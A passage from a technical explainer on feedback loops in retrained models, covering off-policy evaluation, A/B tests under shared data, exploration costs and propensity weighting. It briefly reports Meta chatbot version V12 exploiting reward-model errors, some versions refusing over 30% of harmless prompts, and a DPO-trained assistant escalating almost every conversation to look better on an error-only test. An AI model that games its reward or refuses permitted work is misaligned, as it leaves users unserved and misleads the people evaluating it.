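3. It finds the first wrong decision in each conversation. Another AI model proposes the smallest correction that uses only information available at that moment, and an independent check must approve it.
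4. The customer-service model makes a fresh attempt at that decision. A frozen copy of the same model, which can see the diagnosis and the correction, gives its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the model toward them.
5. The new version must score at least as well as the deployed one offline, hold up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4 and get human approval.

The inspectors also sample conversations that look harmless, so that new kinds of failure can still reach the training data. The team limits the number of nearly identical corrections, often to two or five, to keep common problems from dominating.

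The offline test has 559 simulated cases. The combined score averages the share of cases passed and the share without a confirmed failure. Satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars:

| Version | Cases passed | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
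| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The trend is clearly upward, though engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions. The standard error of each offline percentage is about one point or less, so the small reversals between V1 and V4 could easily be noise. The combined score never fell, but the promotion rule would have kept out any version with a lower score, so an oscillation in that score would not appear among the promoted versions.

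Live satisfaction could have revealed one, but ratings were sparse. The gap to GPT-5.4 widened by 3.5 points from V0 to V1 even though the offline results improved. V0's reported *p*-value of 0.03 implies a standard error of about two points, so a change of that size between two such measurements is weak evidence. V5's lead over GPT-5.4 isn't statistically significant either.

V5's large drop in failures may be partly luck, because Jiang and colleagues chose it as the best of four training variants using the same test that measured the drop. If the drop is real, the next generation will have fewer failures per conversation to learn from. This is more likely to slow improvement than to reverse it, since training starts from the existing model.

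The team had only 280 corrections for V5, and the results depended heavily on how it used them. Training the model to imitate the corrections directly broke it, and it began making tool calls continuously. *Direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to prefer the correction to the original mistake, taught it to hand conversations to human staff in the first turn. That version passed only 15.1% of cases, but its confirmed failure rate was 1.88%, slightly better than V5's, because it made so few decisions. Negative examples were not enough to prevent a useless policy, and a test that counted only errors would have ranked this one above V5.

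### Fifteen generations at Meta

Nie and colleagues' chatbots, which play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, are the closest example of live performance rising and falling. Seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased user engagement. V11 raised engagement depth, the amount of use among people who used the chatbots at all, by 18.2%. V12 then lowered it by 2.9%, and later versions improved again. If V12 was compared with V11, its engagement depth was still about 15% higher than V10's.

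Nie and colleagues say that V12's training exploited errors in the reward model. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. The team then set a 65% limit on this win rate for later versions.

A single dip isn't an oscillation, especially when engineers change the procedure afterward. Other measures also rose and fell. Unnecessary refusals on internal prompts peaked above 30% in V5 and V6 and were around 20% by V15, while emoji use jumped in V11 and V12 before falling. People made the corrections, for instance by changing annotator instructions and the training data mix, although Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting.

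The Meta results also suggest that the best age for training data depends on its use. In one A/B test, the team compared two copies of the same model trained by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's users and the other on prompts from earlier versions' users. The copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth. For reward models, keeping old data worked well. A reward model trained on human preferences up to September 2024 predicted that month's choices with 72.5% accuracy but December's with only 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. After the team added the later data and kept the old, accuracy was 74.2% for both months.

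## Measuring feedback effects across generations

Meta judged most of its chatbot versions by how users responded to them in live use, and Adyen first tested SquareCB in a similar way. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns cases to two policies and compares their average rewards. This shows which policy gets the higher average reward during the test, but not which policy's data will produce the better successor. At Adyen, SquareCB won the first test, but the model trained on its data lost the second by 0.2%.

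A test can also hide such a difference, because companies often train both policies on one shared log. Suppose exploration reduces successes by 0.1 per 100 payments but provides data that raises the next model's successes by 0.3. If a policy that explores shares its log with one that doesn't, both next models get the benefit. The policy that doesn't explore does better by 0.1 every week, so the company gives it all the traffic. The company then gets 0.2 fewer successes per 100 payments than if it had chosen the policy that explores, because it avoids the 0.1 loss but gives up the 0.3 gain.

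### When test arms share training data

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that sharing data can reverse the result of a test comparing two bandit algorithms. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the action with the best average so far, can settle on the wrong action forever when run alone, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions $T$. If it shares data with an epsilon-greedy algorithm whose exploration fades over time, its regret stays below a fixed limit because the other algorithm keeps trying the alternatives. That exploration makes the epsilon-greedy algorithm's own regret grow at least as fast as $\log T$. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the test, even though it would do far worse alone.

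If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the ranking is still correct when the algorithms share data. To check the ranking, Li and colleagues suggest increasing the apparent winner's share of the traffic in steps. If overall performance falls, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Brennan, Lin and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, sharing data between algorithms made users seem to accept an algorithm's recommendations almost ten times as often as they would have if everyone had used it. The researchers also found signs of this interference in a live test that assigned each country to either the existing algorithm or one that promoted recently published content. Among countries that kept the existing algorithm, engagement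 with new content rose more where users' tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. Other similarities between the countries could have contributed to this correlation.

Training each policy only on data from its own arm of the test removes only part of the bias. In the simplest version of Brennan and colleagues' model, an algorithm's data helps both algorithms equally, so sharing the data removes the whole effect of data quality from the comparison. Separating the data in an even split restores only half of that effect, because each algorithm learns from half as many users as it would after a full launch. Unequal arms add another bias, because the policy in the smaller arm has less data to learn from. A company can avoid this added bias by comparing two equal arms and leaving everyone else on the existing policy, outside the analysis.

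Small experimental arms may also exaggerate the harm from poor coverage. If Adyen trained each second-generation model on data from only 5% of its traffic, a full launch would supply 20 times as many records of each rare action. Standard errors would fall by a factor of about 4.5, and the 0.2% loss might shrink or disappear.

Policies trained on separate data can still influence each other through shared features based on recent behaviour, as *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out. Adyen's model, for example, uses the authorization rate over the previous seven days. If both arms contribute to that rate, each policy affects the other's decisions.

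*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the shared log but weights its records differently when training each policy. A second model estimates how likely each record is to have come from each arm of the test, and records that a policy probably would not have produced get less weight in its training. Brennan and colleagues warn that these probabilities may be hard to estimate.

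### What exploration is worth

Recommendation platforms explore partly to find an audience for new items. An ordinary A/B test doesn't measure this benefit, because if one group of users discovers a good video, the platform can recommend it to both groups.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) divides the items as well as the users. For example, 5% of users explore 5% of the items, which keeps the ratio of users to items the same as in a full launch. It counts how many items then receive more than a set number of positive interactions, over 7 days for short-term growth and over three months for long-term growth. *Online Matching* (2023) used a similar design, dividing roughly ten million recent videos into ten slices and giving the experiment on one slice 6% of user traffic. Overall engagement fell by only 0.05%, while more of the collection came into use.

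Adyen can't divide its actions between arms in this way, because removing options from a payment changes the decision. It could instead count the combinations of bank and action that have enough records for a reliable estimate. But a log that covers more combinations is valuable only if the next policy trained on it performs better, and measuring that takes at least one more generation.

### An experiment that runs for several generations

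A test of the whole loop would work like this:

1. The company divides part of its traffic at random into equal arms and keeps them separate throughout. If customers return and react to the policy, it assigns customers instead of single payments.
2. Each arm explores differently but uses the same learning routine, training window and retraining schedule.
3. Each arm trains its next model only on its own log, and calculates features such as recent success rates from that log alone.
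4. The company repeats this for several generations. It trains several models on each log to measure how much they vary by chance.
5. A control arm trains every generation on fresh, uniformly explored data, so no earlier model has influenced which actions appear in its training set.

The control needs two slices of traffic, one to collect the uniform data and one to run the policy trained on it. On the example payment with four actions, choosing uniformly succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the best action. Collecting uniform data on 1% of such traffic would reduce successes by 0.04 per 100 payments overall. For a fair comparison, the company should also train every arm on the same number of records, even if this means discarding some.

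Swapping the training sets can separate a policy's immediate value from the value of the data it collects. With two exploration methods and two logs, there are four possible combinations. In the second generation, Vangara and Egg tested only the two that used epsilon-greedy. If a generation performs badly, engineers can also retrain it on the control's data. If its performance then recovers, the original training data probably caused the problem.

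### How long it takes to see an oscillation

A single 0.2% difference requires little traffic to detect. At a success rate of $p = 90\%$, it is a difference of $d = 0.18$ percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} \approx 436{,}000$$

payments. An arm with 5% of the traffic in Adyen's dataset gets that many in about a day and a half.

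Even less traffic may be enough if the two policies usually agree. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, observes that payments on which both policies would choose the same action add noise but no information about the difference between them. If two policies without exploration agree on 90% of payments, the whole 0.2% effect comes from the other 10%, and discarding the rest cuts the required traffic about tenfold. In one of Jeunen's simulations, giving 81% of the traffic to the more exploratory policy reduced the variance by a further 18%. In a test over several generations, however, an uneven split would also give one learner more data.

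An oscillation takes longer to detect because each generation provides only one score, and random scores often rise and fall in turn by chance:

| Generations | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a perfect zigzag | 67% | 27% | 11% | 4.4% |

Even a perfect zigzag therefore needs nine generations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Using the size of the swings can help. Suppose good and bad generations differ by $d$, and other causes make each generation's score relative to the control vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The number of generations needed for an 80% chance of detecting the alternation is roughly

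$$G \approx 31\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

This gives about 8 generations if $\sigma$ is half of $d$, and about 32, or more than seven months of weekly retraining, if $\sigma$ equals $d$. More traffic reduces only the sampling noise, which is already about 0.03 percentage points a week for the difference between two 5% arms at Adyen. The rest of the variation comes from differences between trained models.

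Both calculations assume that errors are independent from one generation to the next. At Adyen, successive training sets share 23 of their 30 days, so a random error can persist for weeks and look like a slow cycle. If a real cycle lasts two months or more, observing three would take at least half a year.

Comparing each arm with the control removes seasonal effects and changes at banks, as long as they affect both equally. This matters at Adyen because monthly paydays might affect how many cards have enough funds, producing a cycle about as long as the training window. The company could also check for seasonal effects by running two copies of the same loop, with one started a few generations after the other. Seasonal swings would affect both copies at the same time, while the loop's own oscillations would tend to stay out of step.

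### Testing policies on old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would have performed, using records collected under an old one. Egg reports that Adyen adopted it because 58% of its A/B tests were flat or inconclusive, which wasted over 20 weeks of testing time a year.

The methods that worked well at Adyen give more weight to records whose actions the new policy would take more often than the old one did. This weighting requires propensities, the probabilities with which the old policy chose each action, which Adyen's logs lacked. Egg therefore used only the exploration traffic, where each available action was equally likely. If a payment has four available actions, a new policy that always takes its preferred one matches about a quarter of these records.

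The estimates became fairly stable at around a million transactions. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, a million payments explored uniformly over four actions give a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points with plain weighting, so a 0.2% effect would still be hard to distinguish from noise. Dividing by the total weight reduces the standard error to about 0.06 percentage points.

Egg also tried a *doubly robust* method, which combines the weights with a reward model, but its estimates had almost no correlation with the A/B results. He suggests that the poor reward model caused this. In theory, though, the method is unbiased when the propensities are correct, even if the reward model is wrong. So high variance, wrong propensities or a calculation error may have contributed.

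Adyen uses these estimates to decide which policies to test live. Egg considers it worse to reject a good policy at this stage than to let a bad one through, because the live test can still catch the bad one. He estimates that finding better policies sooner gains 9 to 54 million transactions over six months. But the estimates are for a fixed policy, so, like the A/B test, they don't measure how that policy's data affects the next generation.

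*Replay* can partly fill this gap. It goes through a uniformly random log in order and has the new algorithm choose an action for each case. If the choice matches the logged action, the algorithm learns from the result. Otherwise, replay skips the record. If Adyen explored uniformly on 6% of its 180 million monthly payments, replay with four actions would keep about 2.7 million of them. Adyen could use these to simulate several generations of SquareCB and epsilon-greedy without risking live payments. Replay can reproduce selection but not customers' or banks' reactions to a new policy, and it would use far less data than the real system.

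### A reward that pointed the wrong way

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, published in August 2026 by a team at the online marketplace Thumbtack, sets out five checks to make before trusting an offline result:

1. Does raising the reward also improve the outcome the company wants?
2. Does the task need a contextual bandit, or would one fixed action do as well?
3. Can the algorithm learn quickly enough from this reward?
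4. Are the confidence intervals correct?
5. How long will it take for the reward and the final outcome to arrive?

The first check exposed a serious mistake in a system that chose among five push messages. The company wanted conversions, measured over 30 days, but trained the policy on a same-day signal. Users with a higher signal were more likely to convert, but across the five messages the rank correlation between signal and conversion was about −0.8, so the policy favoured the messages that converted worst. With only five messages, a correlation at least that negative occurs by chance 6.7% of the time, so the result is a warning rather than proof.

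The team reproduced the problem with public data on forest types. They trained a classifier with extra weight on rare classes and used its confidence as the reward. Without extra weight, the resulting policy was 50% more accurate than always choosing the best single class, but with the heaviest weighting it was 83% less accurate. At an intermediate weight it was 27% less accurate, even though the correlation across individual cases was positive. If a company uses the weighted predictions as its reward, class weights can therefore cause harm beyond distorting exploration.

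The fourth check guards against estimates that look precise but are wrong. On click records from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, a method based on a reward model gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474% for a policy's click rate, but the true rate was 0.420%. Weighting methods gave intervals that were about 20 times as wide but contained the true rate.

The third check uses replay. In a simulation, two rewards favoured the same best policy, but one was available for every case and the other for only 10%. After training on the full batch, the policies trained with each reward had identical offline scores. In replay, the policy trained with the more frequent reward was up to 50 percentage points ahead early on.

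The team later deployed a reward chosen with these checks. Data from the test's random slice suggested that a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. The test found no overall business gain, which the team attributes to the messages being too similar for the users who produced most conversions. The team did not compare the old and new rewards in a randomized test, so the benefit of changing the reward remains unproven.

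### Estimating feedback from successive models

Hardt's shortcut to the stable point, described earlier, relies on an estimate of the feedback strength from three successive models. With many cases and no regularization, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\langle f_2-f_1,\; f_1-f_0\rangle}{\lVert f_1-f_0\rVert^2}$$

The top averages the product of the two changes over all cases, and the bottom averages the square of the first change.

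Small random errors can badly distort $\hat\beta$, the slope from regressing the second change between successive models on the first. Suppose there is no feedback and each model equals the truth plus an independent error. An error that makes the middle model too high raises the first change and lowers the second. Over many cases, $\hat\beta$ averages about −0.5, which looks like moderately strong negative feedback. Training two models on separate halves of each generation's data would show how large these errors are.

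Outside changes can also distort the feedback estimate. If a bank gradually improves its system, three successive generations of the model might predict success rates of 90.0%, 90.5% and 90.8%. The changes are 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, even if the predictions had no effect on the success rate.

A company can separate the two causes by deliberately varying its predictions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CheckerBoard. The method divides cases by the value of a feature, predicts one outcome for some groups and the opposite for the others, then swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it gets a certain prediction, the predictions are probably influencing which cases arrive.

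In simulations, the method was usually robust to outside changes unless they came more often than the swaps. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback, although the statistical test used a 1% significance level. The researchers also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. On two of them, detection was nearly perfect except when the feedback was weakest, but it failed completely on the third, a credit-card dataset in which only 0.172% of cases were positive.

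Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish drift caused by feedback from drift caused by outside changes. ADWIN often detected the feedback, but it would also respond to an outside change. DDM, which signals drift when error rates rise, missed the feedback in every test, partly because feedback can make predictions more accurate.

CheckerBoard requires a company to make some predictions it knows are wrong, which may be unacceptable in medicine or lending. It also detects feedback only when the feedback changes which cases arrive. It would not detect the suspected loop at Adyen, which changes which actions appear in the log while the payments themselves stay the same.

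### Confidence intervals when errors carry over

A company that estimates feedback also needs to know how uncertain each model is. Ordinary confidence intervals ignore the errors that a model inherits from earlier generations. For a model with a single parameter, Gao and colleagues show that the full variance in generation $t+1$ is

$$V_{t+1} = g^2 V_t + \Sigma$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the variance from the latest sample, and $g$ is how far the next model moves when the current one moves by one unit. If $g$ stays the same, the variance approaches $\Sigma/(1-g^2)$.

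Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated loan market with strong feedback, where $g$ was about 0.57. The formula implies that the correct interval is about 22% wider than the ordinary one, so an ordinary 95% interval should contain the true value only about 89% of the time. After 20 generations of the simulation, the ordinary interval contained the true value 88.8% of the time, and the corrected interval 94.7%.

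Stopping too early caused a much larger error. After one retraining, the model was still far from the stable point, so the ordinary interval contained that point only 4.4% of the time. In the language-model routing test, where $g$ was only about 0.07, the interval contained the stable point 84.9% of the time after one retraining and 98.6% after 55, with or without the correction. With weak feedback, the number of retrainings can therefore matter much more than the inherited errors.

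If the strength of the feedback is unknown, Gao and colleagues estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of the current model in the same round and comparing the data they produce. This requires one altered version for each parameter, so it suits small models better than Adyen's 1,000 boosted trees. The intervals for the stable point also assume that retraining converges, but those for the model at a given generation can be valid even if the loop oscillates, provided that the data respond smoothly to the model.

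## Random exploration and propensity weighting

A company can correct a skewed log in two ways. It can choose some actions at random, which adds records that its policy would not otherwise have produced. It can also give more weight in training to the rare records it already has. The second method depends on the first, because the weights are calculated from the probabilities of the random choices, and weighting cannot help with an action that has no records.

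### What random data costs

The simplest approach is to reserve a small share of traffic in which every allowed action is equally likely. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the advertising company Criteo that chooses a layout for each banner ad. It picks uniformly at random 5% of the time and otherwise favours layouts with higher predicted click rates. Pinterest also mixes uniform exploration into its deployed policy for automated ad bidding, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026).

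A company can instead set a *probability floor*, a minimum probability for every allowed action on every payment. Epsilon-greedy has a floor of $\varepsilon/N$ built in. SquareCB's floor is only about 0.01% with four actions and $\gamma$ = 10,000. The table compares several schemes on one million payments like the earlier example, in which the four actions succeed 94%, 93%, 89% and 84% of the time:

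| Scheme | Records of the worst action | Successes lost per 100 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy at 6% | 15,000 | 0.24 |
| Always the best action, plus a 1% uniform slice | 2,500 | 0.04 |
| SquareCB at $\gamma$ = 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| SquareCB plus a 1% uniform slice | 3,500 | 0.07 |
| SquareCB with a floor of 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.08 |

Adding the floor to SquareCB reduces successes by about 0.055 per 100 payments. The 0.2% loss in Adyen's second test is about 0.18 successes per 100. If all payments were like this one, the floor would make up for its own reduction by recovering just under a third of Adyen's loss. With 15 available actions, though, the same floor would divert at least 7% of payments from the preferred action.

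A slice or a floor also weakens the feedback loop, because it supplies the same number of records of a weak action however good the policy becomes. Whether that number is large enough depends on how finely the company divides its data. With four actions, a 1% slice of Adyen's 180 million monthly payments would give 450,000 records per action. Spread evenly over 1,000 banks, that is 450 records per action at each bank, which gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points on the worst action's success rate. The company could easily detect a ten-point gap at one bank with that much data, but not a one-point gap.

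### Accepting cases the model would reject

Lenders explore by accepting some applicants whom their model would reject, and a bad loan costs far more than a declined payment. Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $600 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 86%. If rejected applicants would repay 75% of the time, accepting 2,000 of them at random leads to 500 defaults and a net loss of $150,000. The data may still be worth that cost if the lender uses it to find a group that repays 95% of the time. The lender would earn an average of $65 on each later loan to that group and recover its loss after about 2,300 loans.

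Exploring near the cutoff is cheaper because applicants who repay 84% of the time cost the lender only $12 each. But it would not identify a group that repays reliably if the model scores that group far below the cutoff, as with the censored groups described earlier.

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object to proposals that begin by accepting every applicant, because a bank probably wouldn't take huge losses in some years just to gather information. Their method limits losses in every round. It uses the trained model for kinds of applicants whose outcomes the lender has seen often enough, and accepts some of the others to learn about them. It also caps the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted applicants who default.

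Suppose the cap on the overall default rate is 5% and the lender has 10,000 ordinary borrowers, of whom 4% default. It can add 500 exploratory loans if 25% of them default. If it assumes that every exploratory borrower will default, it can add only 105.

In simulations on two public datasets, one about credit and one about income, the method accepted more of the people with good outcomes in every group and lost only a little utility. The simulations don't show what random lending would cost a real bank.

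Random acceptance also raises ethical objections. It treats identical applicants differently, and people who default may be left with debts and a damaged credit record. A lottery may still be fairer than rejecting a whole group because of missing data, as happened in Chien and colleagues' simulations, but that doesn't help the exploratory borrowers who default, who number 125 out of 500 in the example. The cap protects the lender more than it protects them. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, though they may not show who would repay a large one.

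A payments company could do the same with transactions it would normally block as fraud. Letting a random 2% through would show how many honest customers it turns away, but some fraud would succeed. A thief who tried the same stolen card 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one payment through. Randomizing once per card instead of once per attempt would reduce this to 2%.

### Inverse propensity scoring

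Suppose the company would normally block 100,000 payments in a month but lets 2,000 of them through at random. Of those, 600 turn out to be genuine. Each payment had a 2% chance of getting through, so each of the 600 counts as 50. The company can estimate that 30,000 of the 100,000 were genuine, with a standard error of about 1,000.

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) extends this idea to any policy. Let $f^*(x,a)$ be the true expected reward and $\pi_k$ the policy that collected the log. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_k$ turns the value of a new policy $\pi$ into an average over the old policy's choices:

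$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,f^*(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi_k(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_k(a\mid x)}\,f^*(x,a)$$

The log can therefore estimate it, using the recorded propensity $p_i$ of each choice:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i$$

This estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. IPS needs no reward model, and it can correct for factors that the log leaves out. In the earlier example, two equally good actions appeared to succeed 91% and 79% of the time because a business rule favoured one of them for trusted customers. If the rule chose at random and the company logged the probabilities, IPS would give 85% for both.

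The main weakness of IPS is its variance. Suppose the old policy took some action with probability 0.02, and the action succeeds 90% of the time. A log of 10,000 payments then holds about 200 attempts and 180 successes. Each success has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, so the estimated success rate is 180 × 50 / 10,000, or 90%. But if the policy takes the action 230 times, with 207 successes, the estimate is an impossible 103.5%. The standard error of the IPS estimate is 6.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if the company had used the action on all 10,000 payments.

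### Reducing the variance

*Clipping* caps the weights at $M$. With $M = 10$, the estimate in this example varies much less, but it averages 18% instead of 90%. A policy trained on clipped estimates will therefore tend to undervalue actions that the old policy rarely took. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) replaces the hard cap with a smooth one that is easier to optimize.

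*Self-normalization* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. In the sample with 230 attempts, it gives (207 × 50)/(230 × 50), which is 90%. The estimate can be slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows. A related method subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that, with the best constant, this method's mean squared error is no higher than that of self-normalization in large samples.

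*Doubly robust estimation* starts from a reward model $\hat f$ and uses the weighted records only to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat f(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\big(r_i - \hat f(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

If the model predicts 80% for the action in the example, the 200 attempts contain 20 more successes than predicted. Weighting these by 50 and dividing by 10,000 adds ten percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 90%. The method is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is right. The table shows how the methods compare for this action:

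| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IPS | 90% | 6.6 points |
| Clipped at 10 | 18% | 1.3 points |
| Self-normalized | 90% | 2.1 points |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 80% | 90% | 2.2 points |

None of these methods can do much better than about two points without a better reward model, because the log has only about 200 attempts with the action.

### Counterfactual risk minimization

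A company can also use the weights to train a policy directly, by searching for the one with the highest IPS estimate. But a search over many policies tends to find those whose estimates are high by luck. Swaminathan and Joachims's *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (CRM) adds a penalty for uncertain estimates. Each record contributes a loss

$$u_i = -\,r_i\,\min\left\{M,\ \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\right\}$$

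and training minimizes the average loss plus a multiple of its standard error:

$$\min_\pi\ \ \bar u + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(u)}{n}}$$

Engineers choose the ceiling $M$ and the strength of the penalty $\lambda$ on held-out data. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary clipped IPS.

Suppose a bank's log has 250 payments. The old policy used a weak action with probability 0.02, and all five attempts happened to succeed. It used a strong action for the other 245, and 220 of those succeeded. Without clipping, the IPS estimates are 100% for the weak action and 90% for the strong one, so plain IPS picks the wrong action. The standard errors are 44 and 2 percentage points. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores become 56% and 88%, and CRM keeps the strong action.

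The loss here counts a success as −1 and a failure as 0, so a policy gets credit only for successes in the log. If failures counted as 1 and successes as 0, a policy that avoided every logged action would get a perfect score.

The penalty favours policies close to the old one because their estimates have low variance. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) explains that when the variance is small enough, the bound on a policy's true loss tightens at a rate of $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$.

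### Would it have solved Adyen's problem?

Vangara and Egg expect CRM to correct the imbalance in their logs by giving underrepresented actions more weight, which would make reward estimates more accurate. That description better fits a reward model trained with weights of $1/p$. CRM trains a policy and doesn't need a reward model, so CRM and the weighted reward model need separate tests.

Weights of $1/p$ make errors on every action count equally. On the example payment, successes then make up 90% of the total weight whether epsilon-greedy or SquareCB collected the data, so the difference in class balance disappears. The difference in coverage remains. A common way to measure it is the *effective sample size*:

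$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use this number at Meta to detect when a few records dominate the total. For one million example payments, it is about 80,000 under epsilon-greedy at 6% and only 10,000 under SquareCB at $\gamma$ = 10,000. SquareCB still has only 160 recorded failures of the worst action, each now with a weight of about 1,000.

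Adyen could use this difference to investigate the 0.2% loss. If a model trained on the weighted SquareCB log did as well as the one trained on epsilon-greedy data, the cause would probably be imbalance or a misspecified model. If weighting made no difference, poor coverage would be more likely.

CRM is better than a reward model in one respect, because it gives an untried action no credit, whereas a reward model can wrongly predict success for an action it has hardly seen. In the FALCON+ simulation described earlier, a perfect policy's log contained action 1 only where it succeeded, so the linear reward model recommended it everywhere. In the simplified version without noise or exploration, CRM would give action 1 no credit in cases where it is missing from the log. Action 2 would keep its average reward of 0.5 there, and the policy would stay perfect. But CRM would also not detect any later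 improvement in action 1 in those cases.

CRM still needs exploration. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if the old policy never takes some actions, learning can remain suboptimal even with unlimited data. They add that the log's coverage of good actions matters most. SquareCB's exploration favours those actions, so a log that is poor for training a reward model may be better suited to CRM.

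Adyen would also have to record propensities, which Egg could recover only for exploration traffic. Epsilon-greedy's non-exploration choices also have known probabilities if the log records which action the model ranked highest and how many were available. SquareCB already calculates a probability for every action, so Adyen would only need to store it. The contract and risk filters set some probabilities to zero, which is harmless as long as the next policy can't take those actions either.

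Adyen does not appear to have published a test of CRM.

### A live test at Criteo

The closest published test comes from Criteo, where Gilotte and colleagues trained a policy to maximize an IPS estimate. On held-out data the policy clearly beat the existing reward model, but its live results did not match the estimate. They suspect that showing an ad slightly changes how the user responds to later ones, which breaks the assumption that decisions are independent. They aren't sure why this would hurt IPS more than other methods. They also don't report how large the shortfall was or whether the policy included CRM's penalty.

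Another method that uses propensities did better. It keeps only the ads that users clicked and draws a second layout for each from the logging policy's probabilities. A classifier learns to distinguish the clicked layout from the drawn one. If a layout has a propensity of 10% but accounts for 15% of clicks in similar situations, its click rate must be 1.5 times the average. The policy picks the layout that the classifier rates most likely to be the clicked one.

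In the live test, this policy got 0.4% to 0.5% more clicks than the reward model, although IPS had predicted 1.5%. Gilotte and colleagues also trained each method only on data from its own quarter of the users. The new method still got about 0.5% more clicks, so its advantage did not depend on data collected by the other policy.

A reward model with only some of the features got 5% to 8% fewer clicks than one with all of them, while the new method lost only 1% to 2% with the reduced set. Gilotte and colleagues attribute the reward model's loss to confounding, because the logging policy's choices had depended on the missing features.

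Criteo's method can discard every failure because clicks are rare, so the successes carry most of the information. At Adyen, failures are the rarer outcome and carry most of the information, which is consistent with Vangara and Egg's claim that they are essential. For a rarely chosen action that succeeds 90% of the time, estimating its relative success rate from successes alone would raise the variance about tenfold, while estimating its relative failure rate from failures alone would raise it by only about 11%. Adyen could therefore try the same method with failures in place of clicks, but it would still need enough attempts with each action.

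### When weighting makes little difference

Propensity weights sometimes have no visible effect. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) adapted small language models to choose answers from a list, using simulated logs that showed only whether the chosen answer was right. The logging policy chose an answer uniformly at random 10% of the time and otherwise followed the starting model. Propensity weights, clipped or unclipped, did not improve on plain regression.

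This fits the theory that a well-specified model needs no weights, as long as every answer has some chance of appearing. Weights may also have little effect on very flexible models, because a network that fits every record almost perfectly has little error left for the weights to change. Yuan cites a 2019 finding by Byrd and Lipton that the effect of weights on deep networks fades as training continues. But Yuan stopped training after at most four passes through the data, too early for this to explain the result.

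In the same experiments, discarding failures lowered accuracy more than leaving out the weights did. With 5,000 logged answers to banking questions, a model trained only on successes was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than one trained on both successes and failures. Random choices were an important source of failures, since 58% of failures came from answers other than the one the logging policy rated highest.

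Gilotte and colleagues got a different result with simulated advertising data. With 500,000 records, a policy trained with IPS scored 0.96 on a normalized scale, while a reward model reached only 0.84 and had nearly stopped improving. The reward model had to learn large differences between users and small differences between ads, and apparently wasn't accurate enough for both. Adyen's boosted trees probably fall between these cases. They are flexible but can't fit every payment perfectly, because similar payments can have different outcomes, so weights could still change their predictions.

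### When nobody recorded the propensities

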